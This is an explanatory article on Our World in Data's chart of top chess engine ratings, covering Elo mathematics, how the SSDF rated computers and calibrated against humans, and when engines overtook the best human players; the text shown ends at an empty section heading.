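# Our World in Data's chart of chess computer ratings against the best human players

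## What the chart shows and what an Elo rating means

Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) is a line chart of the Elo rating of the strongest chess engine in each year from 1985 to 2023. It belongs to the artificial intelligence collection of Our World in Data, a research project that turns long-run statistics into free charts. A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. An Elo rating is a number computed from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score when they play each other. The engines' ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which bases its list on games between computers.

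The computer line ends at 3586 in 2023, while the highest official rating any person has held is 2882. The gap suggests that the best computer is far stronger than the best human player, but whether the two ratings can be compared depends on how Elo ratings work.

### The line and the human marks

Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) published the chart as *Chess ability of the best computers*. The page still had that title in July 2024, but the present one had replaced it by September 2025. The new title is partly an improvement, because "rating" names what is measured, while "ability" suggests something a machine has regardless of its opponents. But its phrase "ever achieved" suggests a running record. The data are the top rating in each separate year, which can fall from one year to the next, as a running record cannot.

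The numbers did not change when the title did. Our World in Data last updated them on 5 February 2024. In July 2026 the series still ended in 2023, and the next update was due that August.

An early version of Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers*, with an axis ending in 2022, has four fixed marks for human levels of play: 800 for a novice, 1700 for an intermediate player, 2300 for an expert and 2882 for the highest-rated human ever. Magnus Carlsen of Norway reached 2882 in May 2014, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The text of the July 2026 page doesn't mention any of the four levels. The marks are annotations rather than part of the data, since the metadata for the dataset behind the chart, Our World in Data's *Computer Chess Elo Ratings* (2024), list only one entity, "Computer chess engine".

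The labels on the lower marks are imprecise. "Expert" is an actual rating class in the United States, but it covers ratings from 2000 to 2199, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes on chess statistics. A rating of 2300 is the threshold for the International Chess Federation (FIDE) title of FIDE Master and is well above what most club players reach. The novice rating of 800 has to come from another organization's list, because FIDE publishes no rating below 1400.

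The top mark matters most, and it is easy to misread as a history of the best human players. It is a flat line at 2882, a rating no human reached until 2014. In 1985, when the chart begins, the human record was Bobby Fischer's 2785, and by 1999 it had risen to Garry Kasparov's 2851. For most of the period, the chart therefore compares engines with a rating that no player had yet reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, which dates the crossing to 2006, compares that year's top engine with Kasparov's 2851, the record at the time.

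### From rating differences to expected scores

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system for the US Chess Federation, which introduced it in 1960. FIDE adopted it in 1970, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. Earlier systems also combined a player's percentage score with the strength of the opposition, but they used rules of thumb to do it. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) objected that a formula without a derivation is likely to contain hidden assumptions, and he based his own system on probability theory. It converts any difference in rating into a predicted score, and any percentage score back into a difference in rating.

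Chess players count a win as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score is the average number of points per game that the ratings predict. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

and B's is 1 − E. An expected score is not a probability of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half and draw half. The formula does not distinguish the two.

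The formula assumes that dividing two players' odds against the same opponent gives their odds against each other. If A scores three points for every point that an average opponent takes, and B scores two for every one, then A is expected to outscore B by 3 to 2, taking 60 percent of the points. Logarithms turn this division into a subtraction. Each factor of ten in the odds equals 400 rating points, so odds of 3 to 1 put A about 191 points above the average opponent, and odds of 2 to 1 put B about 120 points above. The formula converts the difference of roughly 70 points into an expected score of 0.60 for A.

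The number 400 is a convention. The US federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player rated one class higher to score about 75 percent. Exactly 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, and the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477. The University at Buffalo notes suggest that Elo rounded this to 0.5. With that rounding, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent instead of 75.

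FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* explains that FIDE uses a printed table in its official calculations, which the formula closely approximates. The two differ slightly at large rating gaps. The last column below comes from the rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score (formula) | Weaker player's expected score (formula) | Stronger player's expected score in the table of FIDE |
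|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.92 |
| 700 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.99 |

Ratings change when results differ from these predictions. After a game or a batch of games, the new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player rated 1750 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1950. If K is 20 for both, the weaker player gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 rating points, for a win, and the opponent loses as many. The weaker player gains about 5 points for a draw and loses about 5 for a defeat. If the weaker player scored 24 out of 100 in such games, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, because that is the expected score.

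The highest ratings on the chart are 3586 for the 2023 engine and 2882 for the best human, a gap of 704 points. In the same formula, ten to the power of 704/400 is about 57.5, so the human's expected score is 1/58.5, or 0.017. If both ratings were on one scale, a human playing at the record rating would score about 1.7 points in 100 games against the engine, or roughly three draws and 97 losses.

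Games between people can be used to check the formula at such large rating gaps. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared its predictions with the results of 1.54 million games that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. Favorites scored somewhat less than predicted. With a 240-point lead, for instance, they scored about 76 percent instead of 80. Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE on ratings, found that the predictions fitted well if every rating difference was multiplied by five sixths. That correction would shrink 704 points to 587 and raise the human's expected score to 3.3 points in 100 games. But in the 53 games with a gap of exactly 700 points, the stronger players scored 98.1 percent, close to the uncorrected prediction.

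*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a later count by Sonas of 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The stronger side scored 96.5 percent. The figure of 1.7 could therefore be off by a factor of two, but on any reading of this evidence the weaker side scores no more than a few points in 100. The assumption the calculation starts from is less certain.

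### Why ratings need a common pool

Adding 500 points to every FIDE rating would not change the expected scores, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Carlsen would stand at 3382 and a typical grandmaster at about 3000. The games themselves don't determine the overall level of the ratings, and FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one".

Elo compared the chess rating scale with the Celsius scale. Both have intervals of arbitrary size, but anyone can recover the Celsius scale from the freezing and boiling points of water. Chess has no such fixed points, and Elo grouped its scale with the decibel and Richter scales, which also lack them. A player rated 2000 is therefore not twice as strong as one rated 1000. The 2023 engine's rating of 3586 is 24 percent higher than Carlsen's peak of 2882, but that does not make the engine 24 percent stronger. The height of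 the chart's line above zero also has no meaning.

Rating differences are meaningful only within a rating pool, a set of players linked by games with one another. Suppose two chess clubs never play each other. One starts all its members at 1500, the other at 1000, and both then apply Elo's rule with the same K. Every point that one member gains, another loses, so each club's average stays where it began, however good or bad the players are. If everyone at the first club improved by the same amount, their ratings would not change. A member rated 1600 at the first club and a member rated 1100 at the second might be equally strong, or either might be much stronger. Only games between the clubs could settle it, and there would have to be enough of them to outweigh luck.

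Real pools behave in much the same way. Regan notes a proven drift between FIDE's ratings and those of the US federation and other national bodies, although they all use versions of one system and share many players. The gap is wider online. Chess.com ratings run more than 200 points above FIDE's overall, according to the University at Buffalo notes, and the highest exceed 3300. If the chart had used Chess.com ratings for its human record, that record would be over 400 points higher without anyone having played better.

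Administrators can change ratings even within one pool. On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised all ratings between 1000 and 2000 to correct a distortion among weaker players, with the lowest ratings raised the most. A player rated 1500 went up to 1700, which is the chart's mark for an intermediate player.

Even so, there is some evidence that ratings track the quality of play, and not only who beat whom. The Buffalo notes compare human moves with a strong engine's choices and average the size of the errors. For the years 2010 to 2019, the average error fell in a nearly straight line as FIDE ratings rose, and that line accounted for 98.6 percent of the variation between rating groups. A FIDE rating therefore corresponds roughly to a standard of chess. But because the method judges moves against an engine's choices, it cannot easily measure engines themselves, and it cannot show that an SSDF rating of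 2882 stands for the same standard as Carlsen's rating.

ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* quotes Elo as saying that "Ratings provide merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". According to the subtitle of Our World in Data's chart, a higher rating makes a player "more likely to win a game". This is right for two engines on the SSDF list or two people on FIDE's. But the chart's early version invited readers to compare a line for SSDF-rated engines with marks for FIDE-rated people, and the subtitle doesn't limit its claim to players on the same list.

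Engine and human ratings share a scale only to the extent that engines have played people with established ratings. Games between opponents of similar strength are the most useful for linking the two, because when the rating gap is very large, the stronger side scores close to 100 percent whatever the exact gap. By the formula, the weaker side's expected score falls only from 1.7 points per 100 games at a gap of 700 to 0.6 at a gap of 900, and it would take hundreds of games to tell the two apart. The chart's line doesn't show which engines played which people, how long ago, or how much of the distance from 2882 to 3586 rests on games between engines.

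## Where the computer ratings come from

The SSDF, a group of Swedish volunteers, produced most of the numbers behind the chart by having chess computers play each other at the volunteers' homes. It published its first rating list in 1984. Our World in Data took the ratings for 2020 to 2023 directly from the SSDF. It read the ratings for 1985 to 2019 off a Chess.com video, which combines the SSDF's figures with a different kind of estimate.

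### How the SSDF rated engines

In 1995 the SSDF explained its methods. Members ran the games on their own machines and kept written records, and a coordinator phoned them every few weeks to collect results and plan the next matches. The association accepted results only from members with no commercial interest in computer chess. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played well over 40,000 games, and one of them had played 5,770.

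According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), each side in a game gets two hours for its first 40 moves and another hour for every 20 moves after that. PC programs play on two separate machines, so each can keep calculating while its opponent thinks. The SSDF regards matches between computers more than 400 rating points apart as meaningless. It also tries to test new programs against old ones, because programmers sometimes tune their opening moves to beat current rivals and rarely have the old programs to practice on.

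The SSDF calculates a computer's rating by applying Elo's formula to the average rating of its opponents and the share of points it scored against them. The leader in December 2023, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), had scored 63 percent against opponents who averaged 3493. Under the formula, that score puts Lc0 about 92 points above its opponents' average, at 3585, one point from the published 3586. The opponents' ratings depend on their own results, so every new list draws on all the games since the start. The SSDF set the overall level of the list using several hundred games between computers and people.

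Each entry on the list is a program running on a particular machine. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28* (Sandin, 2021) lists the program Pedone 2.1 at 3222 on an Intel Q6600 processor and at 3305 on a newer AMD Ryzen 7 1800X. In 1995 the SSDF estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points.

The following table shows which engine topped the SSDF list at the end of nine of the years from 1984 to 2023.

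| Year | Year-end leader | Hardware | SSDF rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502 chip, 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000 chip, 12 MHz | 1827 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030 chip, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium MMX PC, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | AMD K6-2 PC, 450 MHz | 2607 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | AMD Athlon PC, 1.2 GHz | 2902 |
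| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Intel Q6600 PC, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | AMD Ryzen 7 1800X PC, 3.6 GHz | 3529 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

A hobbyist could buy all of these machines. The early leaders were dedicated chess computers, sold with the program built in, and the later ones were programs for ordinary PCs. The table therefore combines progress in programming with progress in consumer hardware, and both the program and the hardware changed when the rating jumped between 2006 and 2008. The SSDF first tested a program on a graphics card in 2021.

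### The Chess.com video

Our World in Data took the computer ratings from *The Strongest Computer Chess Engines Over Time*, an animation Chess.com published on 20 May 2020. It extracted the top rating for each year by hand because, it said, the data were not available in any other format. A forum post, *The Strongest Computer Chess Engines Over Time VideoGraphic* (2020), reproduces the video's source notes. According to these notes, the SSDF lists were the primary source, but the ratings of three engines came from elsewhere. Chess.com estimated the rating of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, from its results against him. It estimated the rating of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind trained by self-play, from games against Stockfish, and took Lc0's rating from a spreadsheet.

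The additions change the curve considerably. *Breaking the 3100 Barrier* (2020), a Chess for All Ages blog post written the day after the video appeared, records several of the video's ratings, which are far above those of the SSDF's year-end leaders.

| Year | Top engine in the video | SSDF year-end leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue, 2712 | Rebel 8.0, 2337 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, 2853 | HIARCS 6.0, 2418 |
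| 2004 | Rybka, 3003 (mid-year) | Shredder 8.0, 2800 |
| 2005 | Rybka, 3100 (end of year) | Shredder 9.0, 2808 |

The notes explain the Deep Blue rows but not Rybka, which first led the SSDF list in 2006. No SSDF year-end leader was above 3000 until 2008. Part of the difference may come from the scale. Chess for All Ages had earlier used another chart, on which Shredder 8.0 crossed 2900 and Rybka 1.2 crossed 3000. The SSDF's figures for the two are 2800 and 2902, about 100 points lower, and the SSDF lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000. If the video used the level from before that cut, that would explain about a third to a half of the gap in 2004 and 2005, but not why Rybka appears so early.

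Our World in Data's documentation doesn't make clear how much of this entered the chart. It describes a search for the highest-rated engine in each year. Read literally, that includes Deep Blue, which has the top rating in the video from 1996 until HIARCS overtakes it at the end of 2003. But the documentation also describes the SSDF as the primary origin of the data, and it doesn't mention Deep Blue or AlphaZero. It also doesn't specify when in each year the value was taken. Our World in Data doesn't name the engine behind each value, so the best test of whether the chart includes Deep Blue is the value for 1997, which would be 2853 for Deep Blue or 2418 for HIARCS.

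In the video, HIARCS rises to 2896 around the turn of 2004, so a line that follows the video passes the human mark of 2882 about two years before a line that follows the SSDF.

### What Deep Blue's 2853 is worth

The video's figure for 1997 is a performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to score what they actually scored. Deep Blue took 3.5 points from six games against Kasparov, who was rated 2795. That is 58.3 percent of the points, or odds of 1.4 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, and multiplying it by 400 gives 58 points, so the performance rating is 2795 + 58 = 2853.

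For 1996, when Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6, the same calculation gives a rating of about 2675, again using 2795 for Kasparov. The video's figure is 2712.

A performance rating based on six games is imprecise. If Deep Blue had scored half a point less in 1997, its rating would have been 2795, and with half a point more it would have been 2915. Its two wins, three draws and one loss have a standard deviation of about 0.34 points per game. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14 for the average score. A rough 95 percent range for the expected score per game runs from 0.31 to 0.86, which corresponds to ratings from about 2650 to 3100. The SSDF warned in 1995 that even 40 games almost never show for certain which of two computers is better. It wrote that two equal machines might well produce a 28–12 result and then the reverse.

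Even the bottom of that range is more than 200 points above HIARCS 6.0. Some of the gap could come from the difference between Kasparov's FIDE rating and the SSDF's scale, but Deep Blue was a special-purpose supercomputer, and a home PC was unlikely to match it. A chart of the strongest computer in the world should arguably include Deep Blue, although this means that a line built from thousands of games under fixed conditions has one point based on six games against one person.

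AlphaZero's rating came from games against Stockfish, so it includes any error in Stockfish's rating as well as the error from the match itself. If the chart's values for the late 2010s include AlphaZero or the spreadsheet figure for Lc0, part of the step from 2019 to 2020 comes from a change of source.

### The ratings for 2020 to 2023

The last four values are easier to trace because Our World in Data links to archived copies of the SSDF's page. The copies are unevenly spaced, dated 22 January 2021, 31 December 2021, 30 October 2022 and 13 January 2024. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* shows no list between July 2021 and January 2022, so the December 2021 copy probably contains the July list, with Lc0 first at 3581. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-01-06* (Sandin, 2022), dated six days after that copy, puts Stockfish 13 first at 3578.

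The difference could be visible on the chart for 2022. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) lists a newer version of Lc0 first, with a rating of 3591 after 280 games. If that was still the current list at the end of October, the chart's line falls by five points in 2023.

The value for 2023 comes from *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), posted in early January 2024. The list covers 164,540 games by 440 computers. Lc0 0.29.0 ranked first at 3586 (95 percent margin +30/−28, 600 games), and Stockfish 16 ranked second at 3582 (+50/−48, 200 games). A four-point lead means an expected score of 50.6 percent, and the two had drawn their match 20–20. Another seven programs had ratings within Lc0's margin. The list therefore gives little reason to think that Lc0 was better than Stockfish, but it places both far above the older engines.

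The margins are wider than necessary. They match a calculation in which every game ends in a win or a loss, but draws are common between strong engines and reduce the effect of chance on the results.

In the post, Sandin, who had been the SSDF's chairman since 2013, looked forward to seeing the ratings at the top change "as more games will be played" and said that one of the new entrants needed further testing. Secondary accounts treat this list as the association's last, but Sandin did not announce that in the post.

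### How published ratings change afterwards

Because the SSDF recalculates everything for each list, an engine's rating can change years after it has lost the lead. Lc0 0.29.0 entered in May 2023 at 3610, the first rating above 3600, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). That rating was based on 297 games, and about 300 games later it had fallen by 24 points. Stockfish 12 led with 3573 in December 2020, but its rating fell on successive lists to 3568, 3558, 3555 and finally 3547.

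Luck is one likely reason. The engine at the top of a new list tends to be both strong and lucky in its first few hundred games, and its rating falls as the luck evens out. In 1995 the SSDF rejected the claim that new computers start with ratings that are too high. Of the 28 programs it had followed, half gained points and half lost them. It added that most of those that lost points had high ratings, and put this down to "pure chance", but we would expect this pattern if the highest early ratings are partly luck.

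The SSDF had also noticed that the list became "squeezed" as members played more games, with a smaller gap between top and bottom. The same thing seems to have happened recently. In the December 2019 list (SSDF, 2019), Stockfish 10 was rated 3529 and a much weaker chess computer, the Revelation with Hiarcs 13.3, was rated 2772. Four years later, Stockfish 10 had dropped to 3502 and the Revelation was still at 2772.

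A series made from each year's list keeps the ratings as originally published, which affects how fast progress appears to be. The published ratings of the SSDF's leaders rose by 57 points from 2019 to 2023, but on the December 2023 list alone, Lc0 0.29.0 was 84 points above Stockfish 10. The 84-point gap is the better estimate of the improvement because both ratings come from one calculation, although Lc0's rating might have fallen further with more games.

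### Why newer lists can't extend the line

Other testers have continued to rate engines, but their ratings are much higher than the SSDF's. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, rated Stockfish 16 at 3811, while the SSDF rated the same version at 3582. Pohl also rated a November development version of Stockfish at 3920. Adding that rating to the chart would show an apparent gain of more than 330 points since 2023, but at least 229 of those points come from the difference between the lists.

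Pohl fixed the level by hand, setting Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, to 3905. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that no human or realistic Elo numbers exist for superhuman engines. That description fits any list without games against people.

Subtracting 229 points from all of Pohl's ratings would correct their level and put the November version at 3691 on the SSDF's scale, but it would also assume that differences between engines are the same size on both lists. Pohl's test conditions make that doubtful. Pohl gives each engine 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move, on a single processor thread, and starts the games from openings that favor White. Of 39,000 games, White won 36.5 percent and Black won 41 games in total. Engines play these openings in pairs of games, and the stronger engine gains by winning as White and drawing as Black. Such openings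 reveal small differences in strength that balanced openings would obscure by producing more draws. In *SPCC*, Pohl argued that they would save computer chess from "death" for decades.

The measured improvement from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 18 depends a lot on the test conditions. Pohl measured 64 points. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines at three speeds of play, reports 38 points in short games, 20 in long ones and 44 in very long ones.

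The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project founded in 2005, show equally large differences in level. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported a rating for Stockfish 18 of 4093 in Fischer Random chess and 3829, or 264 points lower, in Chess324. Both variants shuffle the pieces at the start, so neither rating is for ordinary chess. Banks advised readers to consult many lists to see how an engine compares with others.

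The ratings also differ because of the statistical methods used. CCRL calculates its ratings with a program called BayesElo, while Pohl uses Ordo, which applies the normal Elo formula. A participant in the forum thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021) argued that BayesElo compresses differences when engines draw many games, and might even have halved the gains of the newest ones. Leaving out draws widens the differences. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, the programmer Ed Schröder rated Stockfish 13 on its decisive games alone (1,157 wins and 46 losses) and got 4098, compared with 3569 on the SSDF's list of December 2023.

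Extending the chart soundly would require new games under the SSDF's conditions, with enough of the old engines playing to connect the results to the SSDF's earlier lists.

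## When machines passed the best humans

On the SSDF's list as published, a chess engine first passed the human record in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. The date's reliability depends on the link between SSDF and human ratings, which rested on a few hundred games, most of them against people far below Kasparov's level.

### How the SSDF tied its list to human ratings

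From summer 1991 to August 2000, the overall level of the SSDF's ratings depended on 337 tournament games that computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. The SSDF had discarded some older games because it believed that people had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. It then found no way to arrange new games.

The association still trusted its ratings at the end of the 1990s. *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), a forum post, quotes a passage from the association's website. There the association said that a computer that played enough games against Swedes would end up with a rating close to the one on its list. It also said its ratings were fairly consistent with results from the Aegon tournament, a yearly event in The Hague that matched people against computers. But the program Chess Tiger was then rated 2696 on the SSDF list, and only 11 people in the world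 had a higher FIDE rating.

In August 2000 the SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprinted the explanation by Thoralf Karlsson, then the SSDF's chairman. Karlsson wrote that the best programs on the latest hardware were getting lower ratings against people than the list implied. He gave three possible reasons without choosing between them: Swedish ratings might differ from international ones, people might have learned how to play against computers, or a list based on games between computers might have a "spreading effect" that stretches the differences between programs. He doubted that anyone would ever find out how well SSDF and human ratings agree, because "so many games against humans will never be played".

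A few months earlier, Tomic (2000) had suggested in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* why the ratings spread out. Chess programs of the time had much the same strengths (short-range tactics and prepared openings) and the same weakness in long-term strategy. A program that calculated slightly deeper than a similar rival therefore beat it repeatedly, but the extra depth mattered less against a person who played differently. If Tomic was right, the ratings at the top of the list were too high and those at the bottom too low, so subtracting 100 points from every rating could not correct them.

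The new level was based on about 100 games played between 1997 and 2000. The human players' average rating was below 2400, and according to Sonas only two of the events included really strong opponents. The SSDF also had to guess how much the hardware in those events differed from its own. The sample was so small that, if a third of the games were draws, chance alone would give a 95 percent margin of error of more than 50 points either way.

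### Sonas's evidence from games against people

Sonas collected games between leading computers and people and calculated the computers' performance ratings. The rating was 2444 for 1995 to 1997 and 2647 for 1998 to 2000, but it rose only 62 points, to 2709, for 2001 to 2003. Over roughly those last three years, the best programs gained about 200 points on the SSDF list. Sonas concluded that the list was drifting upward again, as it had before the correction.

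The 62 points also came entirely from games against weaker players. People rated above 2550 were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier. In a passage quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, Sonas wrote that the world's top 200, excluding the 20 or so players above 2700, consistently scored 35 to 40 percent against computers. At that score, the computers were performing about 70 to 110 points above these players. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) counted seven drawn matches or tournament results in a row between computers and players rated 2700 or higher. He did not believe that computers would inevitably overtake the best humans, and thought that if they did, it might take many more years.

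A program's performance rating could depend on the strength of its opponents, as Sonas himself had noticed. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) reported that computers did worse than expected when they were favorites by more than 100 points, and better than expected against opponents above 2600. At a tournament in Argentina, the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in both sections, but its opponents in one section averaged 120 points less, so its performance ratings were about 2740 and 2620. Donninger (2003), a statistician who had written one of the leading programs, objected in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* that Sonas gave no confidence intervals, and that with such small samples the leading programs might not differ at all. He also questioned whether Kasparov played at a 2800 level against a machine.

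These objections weaken the case for a standstill. A calibration based mostly on opponents below 2550 may understate how well computers would do against elite players, and a run of drawn matches can't rule out a small lead for either side.

### The matches

The best-known matches took place at classical time controls, which give each player several hours.

| Date | Computer and human players | Score (computer first) | Conditions |
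|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 2–4 | Kasparov lost the first game, then won three and drew two |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 | IBM could change the program between games and gave Kasparov no recent games to study |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4–4 | Kramnik practiced for months against a frozen copy and could use it to analyze adjourned games overnight |
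| January 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | 3–3 | Kasparov offered a draw in a decent position in the last game, fearing a blunder |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz, Kasparov | 2–2 | Kasparov wore 3D glasses and played on a virtual board |
| October 2004, Bilbao | Hydra, Fritz and Deep Junior against Topalov, Ponomariov and Karjakin | 8.5–3.5 | Hydra used special hardware, Fritz a laptop |
| June 2005 | Hydra, Adams | 5.5–0.5 | Hydra used 64 processors; Adams was ranked seventh in the world |
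| November 2005, Bilbao | Hydra, Junior and Fritz against Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov and Khalifman | 8–4 | All three people were former FIDE world champions |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4–2 | Kramnik had a copy from mid-October and could see the program's opening book during play |

In 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. It won by one point over six games. Kasparov blundered early in the last game and later blamed tiredness and anger at IBM's conduct. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. AI Impacts does not use 1997 as the date when computers passed the best humans, because winning the match does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. The wide margin of error on Deep Blue's performance rating supports this view.

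The three matches of 2002 and 2003 were all drawn, for a total of 9 points on each side. The conditions in Bahrain in 2002 favored Kramnik, so his 4–4 result probably overstates how strong the human side was.

In the four events from 2004 to 2006, computers took 26 of 36 points, or 72 percent. Chance could account for about 13 percentage points either way, so the computers were very likely stronger than these opponents. Whether they improved suddenly after 2003 is less clear, because their earlier score of 50 percent comes from only 18 games. Steady improvement from a slight advantage in 2002 would fit both sets of results.

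The 2004 Bilbao event is particularly useful because Fritz, an ordinary program, did as well as Hydra, which ran on special hardware. Each scored 3.5 out of 4, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005). The three computers together had a performance rating of about 2830. Hydra's performance rating against Adams was much higher, at 417 points above Adams's own rating, but one more draw instead of a win would have reduced that gap to 280.

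IEEE Spectrum gave two reasons for the turn. Kasparov had retired, leaving weaker players to face the computers, and programmers had learned to counter closing the position with pawns, a strategy that had kept computers from using their calculating power. In his forecast, Sonas had expected people to keep improving their play against computers, but the programmers were also studying the games.

Ponomariov beat Fritz on 21 November 2005, the last known win by a person against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost two games to Deep Fritz and drew four. In one loss he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

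The date also depends on how much time players have. A computer beat Kasparov in a 25-minute game in 1994. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 4.5–1.5 over six faster games, but Anand won 1.5–0.5 over the two classical games. *The Kibitzer* (2003), a chess column, still described a skillful person as stronger than a computer at correspondence chess, where players have days for each move.

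### How firm is 2006?

One way to test the SSDF's date is to undo the correction it made in 2000, or to apply that correction twice. The next table shows the first year in which the year-end leader would have passed each human record.

| Change to the SSDF list | Passes Kasparov's 2851 | Passes Carlsen's 2882 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 100 points | 2002 | 2003 |
| As published | 2006 | 2006 |
| Lowered by 100 points | 2008 | 2008 |

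An error of 100 points in either direction, about twice the recalibration's margin of error from chance, would move the crossing date by no more than four years. The date moves further in one direction because the leaders' ratings rose slowly from 2002 to 2005 and then jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump in 2008 as about four years of progress. To put the crossing in 1997, the SSDF would have to raise its ratings by more than 400 points, since the best home-computer program was rated 2418 that year. The 1997 date marks a supercomputer winning one match, while 2006 is when a program on an ordinary PC passed the human record.

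The date also depends on which human players the computers are compared with. Shredder 9.0 led the SSDF list at the end of 2005 with a rating of 2808. Only Kasparov and Kramnik had reached 2800 by late 2003, and Kasparov had since retired, so 2808 was probably enough to pass everyone still competing. Compared with active players only, the SSDF ratings would put the crossover in 2005, the year Hydra beat Adams.

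Shifting the list does not test for the spreading effect. Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers. Suppose the corrected list was right to put Fritz 6.0, the leader at the end of 2000, at 2607 and exaggerated only later gains. With 300 in the formula, three quarters of each gain would be real, and Rybka's 2902 in 2006 would become 2828, just short of Kasparov's record. With 200, half of each gain would be real, but Deep Rybka 3 would still reach about 2920 in 2008.

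Sonas's figures imply a much stronger effect, with only 62 of about 200 points carrying over to games against people. At that rate, the leader of 2008 would have had a rating of only about 2800 against people. This is hard to reconcile with the matches, or with a tournament in Buenos Aires in August 2009 that Pocket Fritz 4 won while running on a mobile phone. It scored 9.5 out of 10, for a performance rating of 2898. Its opponents were much weaker than the elite, and half a point less would have lowered that rating by about 130 points. But there were stronger chess computers than this phone in 2009.

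Together, the games and the list suggest that PC programs passed the best humans at classical time controls between 2004 and 2008. The published date of 2006 is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence isn't precise enough to establish the exact year.

### The human record was moving too

The human record rose by only 31 points from Kasparov to Carlsen, whose 2882 was still the record in August 2026, when Howard (2026) reviewed the history in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*. The rise is small compared with the uncertainty in the SSDF's scale, and the table shows that it does not change the published date.

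Researchers and critics disagree about whether higher human ratings mean that people got better. In the early 1970s only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700, but 35 players did in July 2026. Critics call this rating inflation, and one suggested cause is the growth of FIDE's list from 555 players to around 560,000. Howard cites studies comparing players' moves with engines' moves, which suggest that a 2700 rating reflects about the same quality of play as in 1971. The top ratings also stopped climbing some time ago, which makes continuing inflation less likely.

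If the players did improve, engines may have helped them. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 16. Half the moves came from the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65, and the rest came from their opponents. The study left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart. The top players improved steadily for most of the period, without the sharp gains the researchers had expected when strong PC programs arrived in the late 1990s and neural-network engines in the late 2010s. Only the juniors made a marked leap in the late 1990s, and the neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players. These results overturned those of *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves that had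 reported substantial gains in both periods.

Bilalić and colleagues also compared the quality of play with each year's top SSDF rating. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice correlated with the engine ratings at 0.75 among the top 20, but only 0.18 among the seniors. Two series that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. But the weaker link among older players, who presumably used engines less, is some evidence that training with engines improved play. If it did, engines helped raise the human record they are compared with on the chart.

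### Playing with a piece missing

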